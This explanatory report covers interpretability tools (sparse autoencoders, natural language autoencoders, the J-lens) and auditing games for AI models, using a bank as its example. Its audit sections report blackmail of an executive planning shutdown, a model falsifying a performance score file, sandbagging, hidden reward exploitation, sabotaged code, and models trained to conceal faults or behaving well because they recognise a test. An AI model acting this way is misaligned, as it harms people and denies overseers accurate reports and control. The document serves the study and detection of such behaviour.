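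Kim and colleagues do see some role for conversation during inspection. Researchers could alter a model's activations while it explains what it is doing, then check whether the explanation contradicts the change. For a bank, conversational teaching seems better suited to training analysts than to approving a model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which the bank could file, but someone would still have to check that the summary is true.

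### Which features people can recognise

Anyone teaching a feature must first choose which units of the network to show. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with directions spread over many neurons in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They identified the directions with a method that serves much the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder.

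Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two further images also activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed responses from the 393 who passed their attention checks.

| Version of the task | People | Single neurons | Distributed features |
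| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weak images matched to the strong ones by subject | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Computer-generated images added | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Colin and colleagues matched the images by subject because people could solve some of the basic puzzles by elimination. If all the weak images show monkeys, for example, people can rule out the new picture with a monkey in it without knowing what the neuron responds to. The matching only partly solved this problem.

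People recognised distributed features more easily than single neurons in all three versions, especially in the deeper layers. Removing distributed features also reduced the network's confidence in its answer more than removing single neurons did, except in the earliest group of layers.

The advantage is only 5 to 9 percentage points, and people already did fairly well with single neurons. The test also uses only images from the two extremes of activation, so it doesn't show how well people would do with the moderate activations that most images produce. Colin and colleagues call their measure a loose proxy for interpretability, because someone can group pictures correctly without knowing why they belong together.

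They describe an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) that came closer to testing prediction. Participants were asked to predict how covering part of an image would change a neuron's activation. They did better when shown images generated to illustrate what the neuron responds to, but not significantly better than when shown ordinary example images.

### Which of two equally good answers people prefer

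A machine can sometimes be easier to understand without being less accurate. *Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with packing problems, in which a computer fits items of different sizes into bins with limited room. Many such problems have several optimal solutions. The researchers showed 73 people pairs of these solutions, asked which was easier to understand, and collected 1,668 judgements.

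They measured three kinds of complexity:

- how far a solution departs from the obvious method of filling the largest bin with the largest items that fit, then moving to the next
- how complicated the contents of each bin are
- how far the display is from listing bins and items by size

When one solution was one standard deviation more complex than the other, the odds that people preferred it fell by 27% if the complexity came from departing from the obvious method, 21% if it came from complicated bins and 31% if it came from a disordered display. The display is the easiest of these to fix, because a programmer can sort it without changing the solution.

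Together, these properties and a control for the layout explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. Since 64 of the 73 participants gave consistent rankings, they weren't just answering at random, and most of what makes a solution seem readable remains unexplained. Participants also only said which solution was easier to understand, and the researchers didn't test whether they understood it better.

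### Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations should accept the correct ones and override the wrong ones. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. Measuring it with a single score can hide a serious weakness.

| 100 recommendations, 80 of them right | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right ones that the officer accepts | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
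| Wrong ones that the officer overrides | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Appropriate reliance | 72% | 76% |

The score improves by four points, but the officer catches no more mistakes than before.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports similar results from a November 2026 experiment. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the AI gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Separating the advice also measurably reduced how often people overrode mistakes. If bank staff behaved the same way, they would fail to override roughly 60% of wrong recommendations, with or without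 an explanation.

Fluent explanations may make people less careful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. People followed the AI more often when its predictions came with explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. People were better at telling when to follow the AI when they saw only its prediction. This comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it as a main test.

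A much larger experiment also found a benefit from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved performance. One possible reason is that readers can check an explanation against the evidence in the report, whereas nothing in a loan application can settle whether the applicant will repay.

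Reviews of the research also report mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations, with an average of 285 participants. In several of them, explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps showed which parts of an image mattered. In others, they slowed people down, increased mental effort or failed to increase trust. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, another review, describes research in which explanations made people accept advice whether or not it was correct. It also describes a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. That study assumed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, which suggests that an explanation is most useful when it makes mistakes easy to spot.

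### Testing explanations on loan decisions

Researchers have built loan tasks that could show which explanations do this. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) sets out a design with six groups. One group judges applications without AI, and another also sees the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy. The other four see all of this and one type of explanation each:

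- the three most similar applicants
- the contribution of each characteristic to the prediction
- a rule that accounts for the prediction
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction

Without a group that sees only the AI's prediction, an experiment can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction. Each participant decides eight practice cases and eight real ones, which leaves little time to learn where the AI tends to fail, whereas a loan officer could learn this over months.

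In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judge a loan applicant on their own, using eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. They then see the AI's prediction and may change their answer. Some groups also get explanations, either on a dashboard or from a conversational assistant. Recording both answers shows whether the AI's advice corrected a mistake or led someone to abandon a good decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) goes further by showing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages. It concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

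Banks often plan for a person to review an AI's decisions, but supervisors have doubts about how much such reviews catch. A bank could measure this with old applications whose outcomes it knows. It would mix in some wrong recommendations, give explanations to only half of the reviewers, and count how many of the wrong ones each group overrides.

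## Reading the inside of trained language models

A reviewer can fully understand a post-hoc explanation and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to look at the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. Sparse autoencoders turn an activation into a list of features, natural language autoencoders turn it into a few short paragraphs, and the J-lens turns it into a ranking of words.

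### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation $h$ using a dictionary with many more feature directions than $h$ has numbers. An encoder gives every feature a strength, which is usually zero, and a decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary. In the standard version, training keeps every direction at length 1 and minimises

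$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the use of features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The difference $h - \hat h$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features with true strengths 3 and 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss is lowest when each strength is 0.5 below its true value, or zero if that would be negative, so the best encoder gives 2.5 and 0. The unexplained part is only 4.5% of the activation's squared length, but the description omits the weaker feature entirely. Some later versions avoid shrinking the strengths by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, though they can still drop weak ones.

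To test a dictionary as a whole, researchers can replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the model and measure how much the model's predictions change. To test one feature, they change its strength and check whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. The label is a separate source of error, because a person or a language model guesses it from the passages that activate the feature most.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used sparse-autoencoder features to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, reported a different answer from the one its calculation tool returned. The researchers had given the model an arithmetic problem and rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.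 Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active in the original problem, which suggests that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The researchers traced the influence of these features and found that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

### Translating activations into sentences

The researchers had got the idea of an early answer from the paper's main invention, the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises

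$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction left out the other 20% to 40%.

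Reconstructions can be accurate even when the text is unreadable, because the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

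To check whether the finished system's descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Some claims in the descriptions are false. When the model was reading about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

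These checks compare claims about the input text with the text itself, so they can't test claims about what the model was planning or suspecting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns that these claims could contain the same kind of error and recommends confirming them by other means.

One way to do so is to edit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's activation at the line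 break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

Adding an activation derived from the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers, even though the edit didn't mention a number. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

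The method also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the trial-and-error stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. Describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to apply the method to every token of a long conversation. Users also cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, because the verbaliser is itself an opaque network.

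### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method that needs much less computation. It builds on the model's output layer, which turns the last activations into words by using a matrix $W_U$ to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older technique called the logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to earlier layers, but the results are often gibberish because the layers in between change how the network represents things.

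The J-lens first converts an earlier activation into the form used by the final layer. It does this with a *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each number of the final layer for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them over the prompts, over positions $t$ in the text, and over the same or later positions $t'$:

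$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then pass the converted activation through the model's own rescaling step and output layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for each token, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

Suppose a nudge of 0.1 along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. The derivatives are 3 and 1, which average 2. A nudge along a direction with a high average makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later, across many contexts. Each token has one such direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

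A vocabulary contains more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only small mixtures, usually of at most 25 vectors, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that part.

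### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers.

To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. In a made-up example, a layer has three activations, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

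| | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the swap | 4 | 1 | (4.6, 0.8, 7) |
| After the swap | 1 | 4 | (3.4, 3.2, 7) |

The two vectors overlap, so the method must solve for both amounts together. It changes nothing outside those two directions, so the 7 stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position and let the rest of the network run as usual. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

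They repeated this on 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A swap could also succeed without affecting any reasoning if the vector for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

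*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to a similar sentence in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The article's own test reads the concept but does not try to change it.

### A small part with large effects

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change answers, but other representations of the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the model's activations after requests such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and tested the two parts separately at equal strength.

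One test prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. The other test used two-step questions like the one about the spider, with concept vectors built from prompts that implied the same intermediate step. A swap succeeded in this test only if the new answer ranked first.

| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
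| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

On the naming test, the J-space part holds about a fifteenth of the variance but is far more effective than the remainder. However, this test favours the J-lens, because its vectors come from effects on what the model writes, and naming an item means writing it. The two-step test is stronger evidence because the model never has to write the intermediate concept. The remainder does better on this test, at 28%, but most of that effect disappears when the researchers stop the J-space from changing in response. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by altering the J-space in later layers.

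A small part can have large effects because later layers respond to it more strongly. In the middle of the network, the MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions of the same length.

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders learn by reducing squared error, which weights all variance equally. A reconstruction that explained 90% of the variance could still miss the small part that determined the model's answer.

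### What the model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the active J-space by deleting the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. They spared words the model was already likely to write next, to disrupt its intermediate steps rather than its output. Heavier versions of the test covered more layers.

| Little affected, even by heavy removal | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
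| --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Trivia questions, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Heavy removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less.

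It isn't obvious which tasks need the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it. Yet without the J-space, the model did much worse on trivia questions, which require recall, while its multiple-choice answers held up. Recognising a fact among several options may depend less on the J-space than producing the fact does.

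The model's performance on school mathematics was also more robust when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate steps reduces the model's need to hold them internally. This makes a chain of thought and a J-lens readout complementary for a reviewer, because a step missing from the text may still appear in the activations.

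But many of the model's computations appear in neither. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time in the middle layers, and that they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. Over 90% of the variance is therefore outside the J-space, and much of it seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, judging from the sparse-autoencoder features that don't align with J-lens vectors.

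A model can use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

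The model thus used the same quantity in both tasks, but the J-lens detected it in only one. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training made it automatic enough. So if a bank's language model had learned to rate applicants from certain neighbourhoods lower, the absence of place names from the readout would be weak evidence that the model treated those applicants fairly.

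### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that fit into a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by building vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's average activations just before each word appeared. The new vectors recovered "photosynthesis" where the J-lens gave only "phot", but they sometimes indicated the final answer too early and missed the steps before it.

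Even if a readout included longer words, it wouldn't show how concepts fit together. For example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Chalmers's worry about lists of concepts applies here too, because "default" in a readout could be a prediction, a memory of an earlier case or something to avoid.

The J-lens also uses a linear approximation. A Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, but a network can respond quite differently to large ones. Averaging across contexts removes whatever is specific to one context. If a direction made the model more likely to write "fraud" in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect would be zero and the J-lens would miss it. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack content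 that the model could put into words or whether the method fails to read it.

These limits matter more for a network like Nubank's nuFormer, whose vocabulary consists of amounts, dates and fragments of transaction descriptions. A J-lens for it could list transactions the model predicts, but it would have no token for "financial distress". A natural language autoencoder would have a similar difficulty, because it starts from a copy of the model under study, and nuFormer can't produce English. Sparse autoencoders don't depend on a vocabulary, so they are easier to apply, though someone would still have to name the features.

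### A replication on another model

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Several discussed the work's relevance to theories of consciousness. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, focused on whether the method works.

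Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory convincing and suggests why it might exist. After processing "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether a question about sport will follow. Many later computations might need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in one standard form that all of them can use. Sometimes the model has to write the word itself, which would explain why this form resembles the one used for output. Nanda regards the J-space as an approximation to this memory, since the memory's concepts need not match tokens exactly.

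Nanda and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. They used only 25 prompts because Anthropic had found in tests that ten work almost as well as 1,000.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
| --- | --- |
| Changing the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into distinct groups | Similar pattern, less clear |
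| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Prompts in other languages or with misspellings | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme, multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result on two-step questions is the most important complication. One such question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", then replacing "France" also changes the answer directly, without a second step. On Claude, the difference in timing between swapping the country and swapping the answer counts against this explanation, but on Qwen swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment couldn't rule it out. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the failures on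 rhymes and arithmetic may reflect a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

Nanda nevertheless says that the core claims replicated. The results support the claim that the J-lens finds meaningful directions in a model from another developer. They give much weaker support to the claim that these directions carry the steps of a calculation. The evidence for that claim so far comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

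The team also found that on puns, poems and other ambiguous text, the J-lens for Qwen often listed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but simply deleting them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that an investigator hadn't considered, and less useful for confirming them. Nanda also expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur.

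### What an edit can prove

A probe that finds "spider" in an activation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing the representation from "spider" to "ant" changed the model's answer, which showed that the model was using it, something that a correlation between the readout and the answer could not have shown, however strong.

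A successful swap shows that altering a representation is enough to redirect the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that representation alone, because the edit may create a state the network would never reach by itself. Deleting a representation tests whether the model depends on it, but performance may also drop because the deletion damaged something else. Researchers therefore compare such edits with random changes of the same size.

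Edits that have no effect are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This suggests that the model uses different representations to write in a language and to answer questions about it. However, the researchers changed only the activations at the question, so the passage's activations still carried the original language. The line-break experiment is more convincing on this point because they made the swap at every position.

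One successful edit also cannot confirm that a direction has been labelled correctly. A direction that meant "six-legged" would have changed the spider answer just as one that meant "ant" would. Using the same edit with different questions narrows the possibilities. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. A direction that meant only "Asian" or only "Beijing" would not explain all three answers.

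Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a form that the J-lens vectors don't match, and it isn't possible to tell which from the failed swaps.

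## Audits and live monitoring of AI models

In the spider experiment, the researchers knew which concept to look for, but auditors usually don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. To test how well audits work, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether someone who hasn't been told what it is can find it. They call this an *auditing game*.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which the model's fault was a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. Human auditors can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, so it is hard to work out how much each tool contributed.

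Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

### Fifty-six models with a planted fault

All 56 models in AuditBench are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include agreeing with users even when they are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

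The auditor runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questions the model under study, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

Some tools only change how the auditor prompts the model. The auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue without the chat format. In an improved version of each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts and the auditor gets all the results at once.

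| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| The three prompting tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |

Five other tools read or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On average, these tools helped only with the easiest group of models.

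| How the model learned its behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of the five tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Extra information can mislead an auditor and make it less effective. One tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty, which often makes the model report faults it doesn't have. The auditor then pursued these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

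The auditor also failed to follow up on good clues. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder for this model showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence, so the results partly depend on the skill of the small model used as the auditor.

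Access to activations sometimes made a large difference. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, because the auditor saw features for AI governance and criticism of government and asked about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools with a helper raised it to 15.

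A bank that buys a language model may only have ordinary chat access to it, which is the top row of the first table. The bank could benefit more from asking the vendor for more flexible ways to prompt the model than from asking for its activations.

### An audit that included normal models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark does not penalize an auditor that suspects every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models were normal. *Sandbagging* means that a model hides its abilities during a test.

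One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging models, which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. The researchers used the password to prove that the sandbagging models still had the ability, and entering it had to raise each one's score by at least 10 percentage points. The team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

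A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, compared with the three it would have got right by calling every model normal. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This let the auditors identify the sandbagger they had missed, but some normal models also improved after training. The final result was still only two out of five. The method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, so a developer who only needs an accurate test score can use it without working out which models were sandbagging.

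The harmless oddities caused many of the false alarms. In an earlier trial, the models were simpler and the first team made little effort to mislead the auditors. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked in that trial, although the auditors missed one sandbagging model.

### What the J-lens showed in audits

Anthropic's researchers have also audited Claude models with the J-lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to say. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. The emails showed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair, so the model could blackmail the executive. Some earlier Claude models had done so, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

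The J-lens readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as the model processed the emails about the affair. Anthropic's researchers then switched off the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" and reran the test, and this time the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

The model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. Switching off these patterns could also have disrupted something else, and customers don't use the altered model. But the result makes the model's original pass much less reassuring. The result also matters for a bank that tests a language model on invented customers, because the model may behave differently with real ones.

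In another case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score. It edited the file that contained the score instead of improving the system. The word "realistic" appeared in the readout as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. An auditor could have discovered the false score by comparing the file with the system's real performance, but the readout added evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake.

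*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports tests on models with planted faults. One model had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests where its code looked unremarkable, the readout at the start of its response included "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". An unmodified model showed nothing similar. Another model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and its readout included "reward" and "bias".

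These two results are weaker evidence than a win in an auditing game, because the researchers already knew about the faults when they read the lists of words. Taylor and colleagues warn that several methods in their own study looked promising after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, but that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have helped the auditors win.

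Word lists are also easy to misread in a bank. An assistant that helps staff investigate scams would often represent "fraud" and "fake" because its task involves them, so an auditor would have to compare its readouts with those of a normal model doing the same work.

Natural language autoencoders give the auditor sentences instead of single words, which may make such cases easier to distinguish. But the auditor would have to confirm any accusation in those sentences by other means, as the researchers did with the rigged calculator.

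### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers can use planted faults to compare tools and measure how often an auditor is wrong. These results can't establish how often the same auditor would find faults that arose by themselves, which may be easier or harder to find.

The models in AuditBench learned their behaviours in a short round of extra training. Such training changes a small part of a model's representations that researchers can often read. A natural fault might be spread more widely, which would make the AuditBench results too optimistic. Llama also had flaws before the researchers added any, so an auditor could find a real problem and get no credit for it.

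Taylor and colleagues' game may have been unrealistically hard. The first team built its models to fool the auditors and directly trained them to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about underperforming in their chain of thought, where an auditor might have noticed. But a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be harder to audit in other ways, because it might respond to the auditor's methods and a single training example might not restore its performance.

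Researchers can already test tools on some faults that nobody planted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. Detecting these failures is a more realistic test of a tool than detecting planted ones. But the collection contains only faults that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out the best-hidden ones.

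An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

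Neel Nanda makes the same point about interpretability. He thinks it can show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but that failing to find misalignment "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

### How a probe works as a monitor

An audit checks a model at one point in time, but new situations can arise every day the model is in use. A live monitor checks the model as it runs.

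The simplest monitor that uses activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by collecting activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fitting the formula that best separates the two groups.

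Suppose a layer has two activations, $w$ is (2, −1), $b$ is −1 and the threshold is 0.

| | Activations | Score | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Second answer | (0.5, 1) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | No |
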